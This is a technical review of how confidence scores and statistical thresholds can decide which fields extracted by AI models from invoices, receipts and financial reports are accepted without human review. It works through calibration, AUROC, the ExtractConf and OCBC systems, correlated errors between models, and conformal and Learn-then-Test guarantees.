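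A check can be strict without blocking many correct values. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), code checked the numbers that AI agents passed to one another, and only 1 of its 266 interventions rejected a correct value. Where the checks ran made a large difference. Without checks, 60.7% of errors remained at the end of the pipeline. A single check at the end only reduced this to 58.4%, because no later agent could act on the result. Checks after every handover reduced it to 16.2%.

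Some studies report only the benefit of confinement. *LLM StructCore* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a system that fills in a 134-item form from clinical notes. For four items, code accepts a positive answer only if the model's summary contains suitable evidence. For active cancer, that means a cancer term and a sign of current disease, such as chemotherapy. These rules cut false positives on the four items from 46 to 14 in 80 notes. Zabolotnii writes that the rules preserved correct answers but does not report how many correct answers they removed.

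### What a convincing test would count

A pipeline with slightly lower accuracy can be much safer. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) trained small models to turn pizza orders into structured data. They compared several output formats and sorted the results into correct, silently wrong, unreadable and refused. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, JSON gave 81.6% correct orders and 14.9% silent errors. A compact symbolic format gave 79.7% correct orders but only 8.3% silent errors, because more of its failures were unreadable or refused. A café could ask customers to repeat an unreadable or refused order, but it would make the wrong pizza after a silent error.

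An evaluation of a confined pipeline can also record what the parser returned and what happened to that output afterwards. In an invented example, the document contains a value for each of 1,000 fields. The parser gets 900 right and 40 wrong, and returns nothing for 60.

| Parser's result | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (900) | 880 kept | 0 harmful repairs | 20 needless escalations |
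| Wrong (40) | 0 corrected | 25 silent errors | 15 useful escalations |
| Missing (60) | 35 good repairs | 5 harmful repairs | 20 useful escalations |

Harmful repairs are also silent errors, so 30 of the 945 accepted values are wrong, a *selective risk* of 3.2%. With the parser alone, 40 wrong values would have been accepted. The model caught 15 errors, introduced 5 and filled 35 gaps correctly, while people had to review 55 fields, 20 of them needlessly.

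Without the parser's results, someone might credit the model with all 915 correct accepted values, although the parser already had 880 of them right. The two zeros follow from the rule that the model can't overwrite a value marked OK. If the model could correct values freely, both would probably rise, and a test could show which rises more. FinReporting's published percentages aren't enough to fill in this table.

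The best test would be to run the same documents through the parser alone, the model alone, the confined pipeline and a version in which the model may overwrite anything. For any two versions, researchers can then count the fields that only one gets right. *VersionRAG* (2025) used this method to compare a parser and a model that extracted details about document versions. Of 869 questions that relied on these details, 32 were answered correctly only with the parser's output and 26 only with the model's, a difference small enough to be chance.

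The choice of documents matters as much as the number of fields. Fields from one company often fail together because they share a layout, so 180 fields from ten companies are weaker evidence than 180 fields from 180 companies. The test should also include layouts the rule writers hadn't seen, since a parser's results on familiar layouts can be as misleading as the perfect score in the satellite project.

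## Can a confidence score tell which fields are wrong?

A status label can't show which values marked OK are doubtful. A *confidence score* is a number for each field that should be higher for right values than for wrong ones. If the score is reliable enough, software can accept the high-scoring fields and send the others to a person.

On familiar types of document, the best confidence scores separate right values from wrong ones well. They combine several kinds of evidence from the page, such as how legible the print is and where the value appears. A language model's own signals are less reliable and often miss errors the model makes consistently.

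### A ten-field example

Suppose a pipeline extracts ten fields, seven of them correctly. The table lists them from highest to lowest confidence score. *Coverage* is the share of fields accepted without human review, and *selective risk* is the share of accepted fields that are wrong. Each row shows both values if the pipeline accepts that field and every field above it.

| Score | Value | Coverage | Selective risk |
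|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.93 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.85 | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.80 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

A graph of the last two columns is a *risk–coverage curve*. The wrong value with a score of 0.93 limits coverage most, because excluding it leaves only three accepted fields. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that accuracy among accepted fields means little without coverage. Here, a vendor could truthfully advertise 100% accuracy on accepted fields while accepting only three of the ten.

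*AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right field has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The definition in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) counts a tie as half:

AUROC = P(right > wrong) + ½ P(right = wrong)

Pairing each of seven right fields with each of three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right field has the higher score in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and scoring every right field above every wrong one would give 1.

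A score is *calibrated* if fields that score about 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The scores in the table are too high, averaging 0.81 when only 70% of the values are right. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the mean score and the share of values that are right, across groups of fields with similar scores. If the top five fields form one group and the bottom five another, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.07, and the error is 0.11.

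AUROC is a better test than calibration of whether a score can find the wrong fields. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.76, because the order stays the same. Giving every field a score of 0.70 would match the overall accuracy exactly, but the AUROC would be 0.5. Developers can repair calibration by rescaling the scores against fields with known answers, but this can't fix a bad order.

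### What a model reports about itself

A pipeline can get a score from the extracting model alone in three common ways. It can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. It can average the log probabilities that the model assigned to the value's tokens. Or it can run the model several times and count how often the same value comes back, which researchers call *self-consistency*.

All three can work when errors are random. If a blurred digit looks like a 3 or an 8, the model may split its probability between them and give different answers on different runs. All three work badly when the error is systematic. In the earlier cash flow example, suppose the model reads the 2024 figure, 1,097, as the 2025 one because it matched the columns to the wrong years. The digits are sharp, so each token gets a high probability. Every run makes the same mistake, so the runs agree. The model may well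 state a confidence of 95%, since the label and the number are both on the page.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often consistent answers to hard science questions are wrong. Members of a graduate course asked models each question 50 times. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 reached that level of agreement on 88% of questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Error rates on graduate-level science are a poor guide to error rates on invoices, but models give consistent wrong answers for the same reason in both.

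Another weakness of token probabilities is that they measure how predictable the text is. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) tested seven models on more than 70,000 fields from documents deliberately degraded to varying degrees. The probability of a value's first token worked better as a confidence score than the average over all its tokens, perhaps because the model chooses between, say, 1,284 and 1,097 early on and then copies the remaining digits.

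The evidence on stated confidence is mixed. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that the confidence stated by models that read images hardly depends on the reasoning behind the answer. It also cites work on text-only models in which swapping the answer left the stated confidence unchanged. A score that stays the same when the answer changes can reflect how hard the question looks, but not whether the extracted value is right.

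In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026), of Zasti AI, used only the model's stated confidence to separate right values from wrong ones and got an AUROC of 0.845. The model, Claude Sonnet 5, extracted 13,859 values from the text of 800 receipts, and 49% were right. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* found that confidence scores ranged from nearly perfect to severely overconfident, and that more capable Claude models gave better scores. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with 200 multiple-choice questions, newer models were not always better calibrated.

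So stated confidence is worth testing on the model in question. Its reliability also depends on the task. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) found scores most trustworthy when the model looks up a value and least trustworthy when it writes a free description. One of the better estimation methods had a lower AUROC in Chinese than in English for four of five models, so each language is worth checking separately in a system like FinReporting.

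These signals are of limited use in FinReporting because a parser assigns no token probabilities and returns the same value every time it runs. Any confidence score for a parser's value has to come from the page or from a second reading.

### ExtractConf reads each document twice

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, describes a system called ExtractConf that uses both. Kumar works at the financial software company Perfios. The system scores a value in four steps:

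1. GPT-4o receives the document and a request for a particular field, and returns a value. Kumar names this call the Hunter. It tends to produce something for every field, so its typical error is a made-up value for a field that is absent or unclear.
2. In a separate call, the Mapper, GPT-4o scans the whole document and lists the values it finds. This call tends to miss inconspicuous values, but it is less likely to invent one.
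3. OCR software reads the page and reports the position of each word and how sure it is of the reading. Code uses this to locate the text that each call relied on.
4. A classifier built from decision trees turns 40 measurements into one score between 0 and 1. The measurements cover token probabilities, OCR quality, agreement between the two calls, position on the page and the type of field.

If the Hunter returns a discount and the Mapper doesn't list one, the score should fall, because asking for a discount may have led the Hunter to produce one. If both return the same number from opposite corners of the page, the match may be a coincidence. Running the Hunter five times could not reveal either problem.

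Kumar trained the classifier on 1,072 fields from DocILE, a collection of real business invoices, and tested it on 267 others. GPT-4o had extracted 73.4% of the values correctly. AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, is roughly the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower score is better.

| Evidence behind the score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.146 |
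| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.145 |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.744 | 0.138 |
| Trained classifier, position only | 0.814 | 0.103 |
| Trained classifier, agreement between the two calls only | 0.828 | 0.102 |
| Trained classifier, token probabilities only | 0.880 | 0.076 |
| Trained classifier, OCR only | 0.896 | 0.079 |
| Trained classifier, everything except the Mapper | 0.911 | 0.065 |
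| Trained classifier, everything | 0.928 | 0.043 |

Most of the rise in AUROC from 0.705 to 0.928 can be achieved without reading the document twice. A classifier that uses the lowest, average and spread of the token probabilities, along with the field type, already reaches 0.880. Someone with labelled fields and access to token probabilities can therefore get much of the benefit with little added complexity. Adding the Mapper raised the AUROC by only 0.017, though it cut the AURC by a third.

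The test set is also small, with about 71 wrong fields, so each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The order of the top few rows could easily change with another sample.

Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy in the top confidence band and repeatedly says that this holds at 80% coverage. That is impossible because only 73.4% of the values were right, so even a perfect confidence score would be at most 92% accurate at that coverage. The test set has about 196 right values, so 99.1% can only mean one error among 106 to 117 accepted fields, which is 40–44% coverage. Accepting two fields in five with about 1% errors would still be a good result on invoices this difficult.

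Kumar then applied the classifier, without retraining it, to 828 fields from CORD, a collection of receipts. The AUROC was 0.858. Accepting only fields that scored above 0.5 would have cut the error rate from 11.4% to 4.6% and kept about 81% of the fields. The scores therefore still ranked fields fairly well after the move from invoices to receipts, but they were no longer well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.237. Rescaling them on labelled receipts reduced this to 0.025. Kumar suggests that about 165 labelled fields are enough for the rescaling. However, the experiment used five-fold cross-validation, which normally fits on about 662 of the 828 fields and tests on the other 165 or so, so it doesn't show that 165 are enough.

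### The OCBC system checks where a value sits

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. A model reads the page image and returns each value with a stated confidence, and code looks for the value among the words that OCR found. The system then calculates 34 measurements in three groups, which the team calls channels.

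The perception channel has 11 measurements of whether the model could read the value properly. They include the sharpness and contrast of the image around the value, the difference between the model's reading and the OCR text, the share of easily confused characters such as 0 and O, and the model's stated confidence.

The layout channel has 15 measurements and asks whether the value is where this field normally appears. Code finds the nearest word that could be the value's label, preferably to its left on the same line, and calculates

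z = (centre of value − centre of label) / height of label.

Dividing by the height makes z comparable between large and small pages. The code finds up to 50 past documents whose text covers similar parts of the page and uses them to estimate how likely this z is for the field. If the archive has no similar page, the code uses the field's usual position in all documents, which gives a much vaguer estimate. If a value occurs several times on the page, the code averages over all the occurrences, because taking only the best one would make a wrong value look right whenever one copy happened to be in a suitable place.

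The validation channel has eight measurements. Seven are fixed-rule checks, such as whether a date is valid and whether net amount plus tax equals the gross amount. The eighth records whether a second model returned the same value.

Another classifier built from decision trees combines all of these into one probability. The team tested it on DocILE, synthetic invoices from the FATURA collection and advertising orders from the VRDU collection. Each cell gives the AUROC for Qwen3.6-27B, then for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, except in the last column, where the system merges their outputs.

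| Documents | Agreement across five runs | Stated confidence | Three channels | With both models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE | 0.728 / 0.660 | 0.736 / 0.702 | 0.911 / 0.908 | 0.915 |
| FATURA | 0.605 / 0.544 | 0.614 / 0.597 | 0.990 / 0.996 | 0.997 |
| VRDU | 0.629 / 0.560 | 0.597 / 0.550 | 0.921 / 0.934 | 0.928 |

One broadcasting document shows how the channels can flag an error that a model's stated confidence misses. Gemini returned 08/06/2020 as the issue date, with a stated confidence of 99.5%. That date was printed clearly, but it was the time stamp in the footer, and the correct date was 07/21/2020. Because an issue date rarely appears in a footer, the system scored Gemini's value at 0.083. It scored Qwen's correct value at 0.943.

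The stated-confidence baseline may be unusually weak. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst-calibrated confidence among the models in *ConfidenceBench*, and the OCBC team switched off reasoning in both of its models. In Gurram's test with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, combining stated confidence with four other signals still helped, but much less. It raised the AUROC from 0.845 to 0.871 with a simple formula and to 0.925 with decision trees that also used details such as the field's type.

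The nearly perfect results on FATURA should also be read with caution. About 40% of the values were wrong, and the score found almost all of them, which suggests that the errors follow a pattern, such as one field that fails on every copy of a template. A classifier trained on the same templates could learn that pattern, but the pattern probably wouldn't hold for a new template.

### Where do the errors come from?

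In Kumar's study, OCR measurements alone predicted errors better than token probabilities did, but the difference was 0.016, well within the margin of error. This is weak support for Kumar's conclusion that the document causes most extraction errors. Also, the two most influential measurements, as Kumar defines them, record how closely the text around the value matches what the model returned, which makes them more like an evidence check than a test of print quality.

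Jin and colleagues got a different result. They used a method that divides credit for each prediction among the measurements, and layout received 49%, perception 39% and validation about 12%. Part of that 12% came from agreement with the second model, which was among the more influential measurements, so the fixed rules contributed even less. The researchers explain that the wrong values were well formed (a date taken from a footer is still a valid date) and that no field on these documents had a check digit.

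Position seems to matter much more at OCBC than in ExtractConf, probably because the two systems use it differently. ExtractConf compares the places where its two calls found a value, and these can match because both calls took the date from the footer. The OCBC system compares the place with past documents, so it can detect a value that the model read correctly but assigned to the wrong field. Three of the four errors that the team describes in detail are like this: the footer date, a sender's name in place of the customer's and an employee's name in place of the vendor's. In the fourth, the model added a station's call sign to the correct vendor name, and the system caught this mainly from the OCR text and the value itself, not from its position.

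The method behind these percentages splits the credit between signals that carry the same information, although the system might do equally well with only one of them. The percentages may therefore differ from the results of an ablation, in which researchers remove a signal and measure the loss in performance. The most influential signal at OCBC was the number of similar layouts in the archive, which reflects how familiar the page is more than what went wrong.

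The systems' AUROCs on DocILE, 0.928 and 0.915, can't be used to tell which explanation is better. GPT-4o got 73% of the fields right in Kumar's test, while OCBC's models got only 52–54% right in theirs, so the two tests must differ in their fields or their grading.

The digits of the wrong cash flow figure, 1,097, are legible and match the page exactly, so OCR measurements would raise its score. Its distance from the label would lower the score if past reports from the same company put the current year first. But if the company had just reversed its columns, the same measurement would favour the wrong figure.

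### When two models agree

A second model can expose an error that the first one makes every time. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a signal from the first model alone can only show how confident it is, not whether that confidence is justified. A second model helps less the more often both make the same mistake.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge false claims. Gorbett and Shaham work at the bank Capital One and Jana at Columbia University. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

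p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%, so the second model misses more than a third of the first one's errors.

Pairing models from different developers made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim in a test of 15 open models by Gorbett and colleagues. The test used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' error rates varied so much that they mattered more than the family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more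 similar mistakes. It is still sensible to check a repair with a model from another family, but choosing an accurate checker probably matters more.

Agreement between two models should be better evidence of correctness for extracted values than for true-or-false claims. Two models that wrongly accept a claim necessarily agree, but two that misread a table for unrelated reasons rarely produce the same number. They can still agree on a wrong value if both make the same mistake, such as taking a date from the footer or a figure from last year's column.

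In the OCBC test, merging the two models' outputs changed the AUROC by between −0.006 and +0.007 compared with using one model's three channels. Merging barely improved how well the scores ranked the fields, but choosing the higher-scoring of two conflicting values let the system approve more fields automatically.

Agreement reveals even less when the models share a faulty input. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four open models search 15,600 annual reports for numerical limits in loan agreements, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Fixed rules selected the passages, and every model read the same ones with the same prompt. Gun treats each model's error as a shared part c plus its own part e. For two models that extract an amount with true value y, the difference is

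(y + c + e₁) − (y + c + e₂) = e₁ − e₂.

Comparing the models can't reveal errors they share, because those errors don't make them disagree. When Gun also counted passages from loan documents attached to the reports, the share of reports in which each model found limits rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but the rate of disagreement between any two of the four models changed by at most 0.3 points. Before that change, all four had been missing the same limits.

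Gun then had models from Anthropic and OpenAI read a sample of the full filings. They confirmed the limit in 138 of the 140 cases where all four original models had found one, and found a limit in 16 of the 220 cases where all four had found none. After weighting the sample, Gun estimates that about 5% of the unanimous "none" answers were wrong, and that all four models missed the limit in one in eight of the reports that contain one. All 16 sampled misses came from rules the four models shared, such as which passages the software selected and which clauses the prompt asked for. Agreement between models is therefore more trustworthy when they find a value than when they find none.

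Some pipelines give agreement much more weight than this evidence supports. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice system from the software company Tesisquare and the Polytechnic University of Turin. The system raises a field's confidence when several models agree, and raises it to "near certainty" when checks such as subtotal plus tax equals total succeed. But amounts that all come from the wrong column can pass such checks, as in the cash flow example. It is safer to lower the score a lot when a check fails and raise it only a little when one passes, or to have a classifier learn the weights from labelled data.

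### What happens with a new type of document

Such classifiers need fields with known answers, from documents that resemble those the pipeline will process. In *VERDICT*, Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026) at Quantiphi, an AI services company, measured what happens otherwise. Their system uses a small open model to mark where each extracted value is on the page, then scores the value and the location separately.

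The team trained the scoring on 75,469 fields from invoices and other business documents. On similar documents, the AUROC for values was 0.940. On notices from large shareholders it was 0.611, and on registration forms for foreign agents it was 0.783. With a threshold of 0.90, the system accepted 34% of the fields in the shareholder notices, and 82% of those were right. Of all the fields in those notices, 77% were right, so the score was of little use there.

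The model's internal activity was the most informative signal on familiar documents. Before the team trained the model to find locations, adding this signal raised the AUROC for values from 0.730 to 0.914. On unfamiliar forms, the activity still contained the information, but the classifier no longer interpreted it correctly. For locations, about 120 labelled fields from the new type of form largely solved the problem, raising the AUROC from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registration forms. Harikrishnan and colleagues don't report the same experiment for values, so 120 fields may not be enough to restore the score for those.

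Replacing the extracting model weakens the confidence score less than changing the documents does. When the team switched from Gemini 3 Flash to Claude Haiku 4.5, the AUROC for values on familiar documents was 0.956. Kotte found something similar with a small classifier that judges values extracted from photograph descriptions. Using it to choose among six models' answers raised F1 from 0.745 to 0.890, and to 0.874 or 0.884 when its training had excluded two of the six models. But Kotte trained it on 248,964 labelled descriptions, all of the same kind.

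Jin and colleagues argue that banks already have plenty of labels in their archives of approved documents, and that routine spot checks supply new ones. But an archive also contains errors nobody noticed. If clerks regularly approved the footer date as the issue date, a classifier trained on their approvals would learn to give that mistake a high score.

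## Can the error rate of automatically accepted fields be guaranteed?

A confidence score only ranks fields, so someone has to choose the *threshold*, the score at which software starts accepting fields without review. Most organisations would like a guarantee about the error rate among accepted fields. Statistical methods can provide one for any extraction system and any score, as long as future fields resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In real documents they often don't, and methods that allow for the difference may accept very few fields.

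### Choosing a threshold

The organisation first picks a target α, the highest selective risk it will tolerate. It also needs a *calibration set* of fields whose correct values are known. For any threshold, code can then count how many of these fields the software would accept and how many of the accepted values are wrong.

Choosing the lowest threshold at which the observed error rate is at most α does not guarantee the target, because a threshold can meet it by luck. In the ten-field example from the previous section, the three highest-scoring values were all right, but three fields are too few to show that the error rate is zero.

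The *add-one rule* allows for luck by counting one extra accepted field and assuming that it is wrong. It takes the lowest threshold at which

(1 + errors among accepted fields) / (1 + accepted fields) ≤ α.

If no threshold qualifies, every field goes to review. For the ten-field example, the rule gives these results, leaving out the two strictest thresholds:

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Add-one rate |
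|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.93 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.90 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.85 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 9 | 2 | 22% | 30% |
| 0.40 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 36% |

When α is 25%, the rule sets the threshold at 0.80 and accepts seven fields. When α is 10%, it accepts none, because even with no errors it would need at least nine fields to reach 1/10.

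According to Gurram, the rule keeps selective risk at or below α on average. If many organisations each drew their own calibration set and applied the rule, the mean of their error rates would be at or below α.

The standard proof of an error guarantee for threshold rules requires that the risk never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted fields, can rise. In the table, moving the threshold from 0.80 to 0.93 raises the observed error rate from 14% to 25%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the general method, shows that without this condition the guarantee can fail by an arbitrary amount.

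The failure is usually small in practice. Angelopoulos (2026) shows in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* that its size depends on how far the threshold moves when one example is removed from the calibration set. With a reasonable score, the threshold barely moves. In a test on an image classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, a similar rule without the extra error fell just short of the target, and the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026) prove in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* that with m candidate thresholds and n calibration examples, the excess is at most on the order of √(log m / n), so using four times as many examples halves this limit.

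### A promise that holds with a stated probability

An organisation normally has one calibration set, so an error rate averaged over many hypothetical sets gives it little assurance. If that average is just below the target, almost half of the possible sets may still give an error rate above the target.

*Learn-then-Test* is a procedure with a stronger promise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold it selects has a selective risk of at most α. The organisation chooses δ, the chance of failure it will accept, and 10% is a common choice. A simple version works like this:

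1. List the candidate thresholds in advance, from the strictest to the most lenient.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted calibration fields, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate the chance of finding k or fewer errors in n fields if the true error rate were exactly α.
4. If that chance is at most δ, certify the threshold and go on to the next one. Otherwise, stop.
5. Use the last certified threshold. If there is none, send every field to review.

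The procedure can test many thresholds and still have at most a δ chance of certifying a bad one, meaning one whose true selective risk is above α. As *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) explains, the procedure can't certify any bad threshold without first certifying the strictest bad one, and the chance of that is at most δ. This argument still works when selective risk rises and falls along the list.

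The stronger guarantee requires more accepted calibration fields. The table shows how many each method needs at a target of 5%, with δ at 10%.

| Errors found | Add-one rule | Learn-then-Test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 45 |
| 1 | 39 | 77 |
| 2 | 59 | 105 |
| 5 | 119 | 184 |

The procedure stops at the first threshold that fails, so the list should begin with one that accepts enough fields to pass. Given these numbers, a threshold that accepts only 20 fields would fail even if all 20 were right, and the procedure would never test the other thresholds.

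### Why some fields always need review

No choice of threshold can make up for an extraction system that is wrong too often. Let μ be the share of all extracted values that are wrong and r the share that goes to review. If the accepted fields meet the target, their errors make up at most α(1 − r) of all fields. The errors sent to review can't exceed r, the number of fields sent. Therefore

μ ≤ α(1 − r) + r, which gives r ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

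In Kumar's test on business invoices, 26.6% of the fields were wrong. To get the error rate of accepted fields down to 5%, at least (0.266 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 23%, of all fields need review. With a score that perfectly separated wrong fields from correct ones, a user could send 61 of the 71 wrong fields to review and accept the other 206 fields, 10 of which would be wrong (4.9%).

Real scores also send correct values to review, so the actual share of fields reviewed will be higher. If the score doesn't help distinguish correct values from wrong ones, every group of accepted fields has the same error rate as the whole, and the only way to meet the target is to review everything. Kotte recommends calculating the minimum before calibrating anything. An organisation that can review only 10% of its fields would then know straight away that it needs a better extraction system.

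By the same result, software can accept at most (1 − μ) / (1 − α) of the fields, where 1 − μ is the share of correct values and α is the target error rate.

### How often can anyone certify a threshold?

Kotte tested 716 configurations, each combining a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. The six open models had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Seven of the eight datasets involved finding names in text or answering factual or multiple-choice questions. The eighth had 600 tasks in which the model extracted fields as JSON. Kotte calibrated on 60% of each dataset, tested on the rest and set δ to 10%.

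The number of configurations with a certified threshold depended on which of three formulas was used for the upper limit on the error rate. The simplest, Hoeffding's, adds a margin of √(log(2/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate, and it certified a threshold in 51 configurations. A formula that accounts for how much the errors vary certified one in 72, and a formula based on a sequence of imaginary bets did so in 80, or 11% of all configurations.

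On the main split of the data, no certified threshold exceeded its target error rate in the test. Over five different splits, the betting method failed in 1 of 409 cases, although δ would have allowed about 41. This suggests that the formulas are too cautious. A tighter formula, which Kotte examined as an alternative, certified 94 configurations and failed in 6 of 479 cases over the five splits.

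For fields that are simply right or wrong, the number of calibration fields needed depends heavily on the formula. At a target error rate of 5%, Hoeffding's margin requires 600 calibration fields without a single error, while the exact calculation in step 3 above requires only 45.

Most configurations failed because the models made too many errors. On the seven harder datasets, average error rates ranged from 33% to 80%, so a target of 10% would require reviewing at least 26% to 78% of the outputs, depending on the dataset. On the JSON tasks the average was 3.3%, and certification was usually easy. Kotte warns that these tasks came from templates, which may have made them unusually regular. The 11% therefore depends mostly on which tasks and models Kotte chose, and is little help in estimating how many invoice systems could get a certificate.

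### Three ways the promise fails on receipts

Gurram applied these methods to the receipts from the previous section, where Claude Sonnet 5 got 49.0% of 13,859 values right. Gurram randomly split the 800 receipts in half 40 times, each time using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The target error rate was 10%.

The add-one rule didn't work reliably on its own. Gurram traced this to three causes, using an earlier set of 6,901 values from half of the receipts.

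**Fields on the same receipt, or from the same company, often fail together.** Gurram estimates that this clustering reduced the effective size of the calibration set by a factor of 1.84 to 2.45 across three collections of documents. The error rate averaged 10.5%, only slightly above the 10% target, but it exceeded the target in half of the splits. When Gurram set separate thresholds for many small groups of fields, the average rose to 12.2% and 78% of the splits missed the target.

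**The score was trained on the calibration fields.** Gurram's best score came from decision trees trained on labelled fields. When Gurram used the same fields to train the trees and set the threshold, the software accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong and 95% of the splits missed the target. The trees had partly memorised the calibration fields, so their scores looked better there than on new receipts. Training on one half of the calibration receipts and setting the threshold on the other half reduced the share of fields accepted to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%. The problem hardly affected a simple formula with few parameters, which is probably why people overlook it until they switch to a more powerful score.

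**Too many fields have the same score.** A threshold must accept all fields with the same score or none of them. During one run, a program that compared each value with the text around it failed without raising an alarm and returned zero for every field. The number of distinct scores dropped to 257, and the top of the ranking contained blocks of 221 and 183 tied fields. The smallest group that a threshold could accept had 245 fields and an error rate of 11.4%, so no threshold could qualify. When Gurram set the program's output to zero in the earlier data, the share of fields accepted with a certificate fell from 3.0% to 0.1%.

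### How much does a valid promise cost?

After fixing these problems as far as possible, Gurram compared several guarantees on all 13,859 values. The table shows averages over the 40 splits. The probability in the lower three rows is 90%.

| Type of promise | Treated as independent | Coverage | Measured error | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average, decision-tree score | Fields | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
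| On average, simple score | Fields | 21.2% | 9.5% | 35% |
| With a stated probability | Fields | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, adjusted for clustering | Fields, but fewer of them | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| With a stated probability | Documents | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Only the last row's assumption suits receipts. It treats each receipt as a separate draw and allows the fields within a receipt to fail together in any way. However, software can then accept only 6.0% of fields, compared with 31.8% under the average promise.

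The guarantee accounts for only part of that drop, because the top row also uses the better score. All the other rows use the simple formula, with separate thresholds for three groups of fields, based on how clearly code could locate the value on the receipt. Among those rows, coverage falls from 21.2% to 6.0%, which is still a large loss.

The 6.0% is also an average over 40 splits. The method accepted nothing in 19 of them and about 11% in the others. The last row limits a slightly different quantity, the average of the individual receipts' error rates, so a receipt with two accepted fields counts as much as one with thirty. Gurram fitted the simple score on the same receipts used to set the threshold. Using separate receipts reduced coverage to 0.6%, mainly because it left only half as many for setting the threshold.

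These figures are low largely because there were only 400 calibration receipts. Hoeffding's margin for 400 documents is at least 5.4 percentage points at a probability of 90%, so certifying an error rate of at most 10% would require an observed rate below 4.6%, even before any allowance for testing several thresholds. Halving the margin takes four times as many documents, which a bank could probably supply more easily than a researcher.

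More accurate extraction also helps. On a collection of scanned forms where Claude Sonnet 5 got 67.6% of values right, the guarantee that holds on average allowed 49.1% coverage. Learn-then-Test certified 28.0% when fields were treated as independent. On the receipts, weaker models produced weaker scores. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average guarantee allowed only 16.7% coverage, and almost no fields could be accepted under the guarantees that hold with a stated probability.

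Gurram also had three annotators independently check 149 fields that the software had accepted under a version of the average promise. Two were wrong, or 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 4.8%. The error rate for this version was 9.7% when measured against the automatic labels.

Gurram's explanation is that the automatic labels are too strict. Annotators judged 21% of the values marked as errors to be correct and found no errors among the values marked correct. But removing 21% of the errors would only lower the error rate from 9.7% to about 7.7%, which is well outside the interval. The mislabeled values may be concentrated among high-scoring fields, where a value marked wrong is more likely to be correct but formatted differently. Either way, the guarantee covers only agreement with the labels. Here the labels made the software too cautious, but labels that missed real errors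 would make it accept too many fields.

### What do the OCBC approval rates rest on?

The approval rates for OCBC's confidence system look much better. Jin and colleagues report how many fields the system could accept while keeping the error rate at or below 5%, 10% or 20%. The table shows their results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and for the merged output of Gemini and Qwen3.6-27B. The "Most possible" column gives the limit (1 − μ) / (1 − α), calculated from Gemini's accuracy.

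| Documents | Target error | Gemini's stated confidence | Three channels, Gemini | Most possible, Gemini | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocILE | 5% | 0.1% | 21.4% | 56.6% | 28.1% |
| DocILE | 10% | 0.1% | 42.6% | 59.8% | 49.4% |
| DocILE | 20% | 0.6% | 61.1% | 67.3% | 66.5% |
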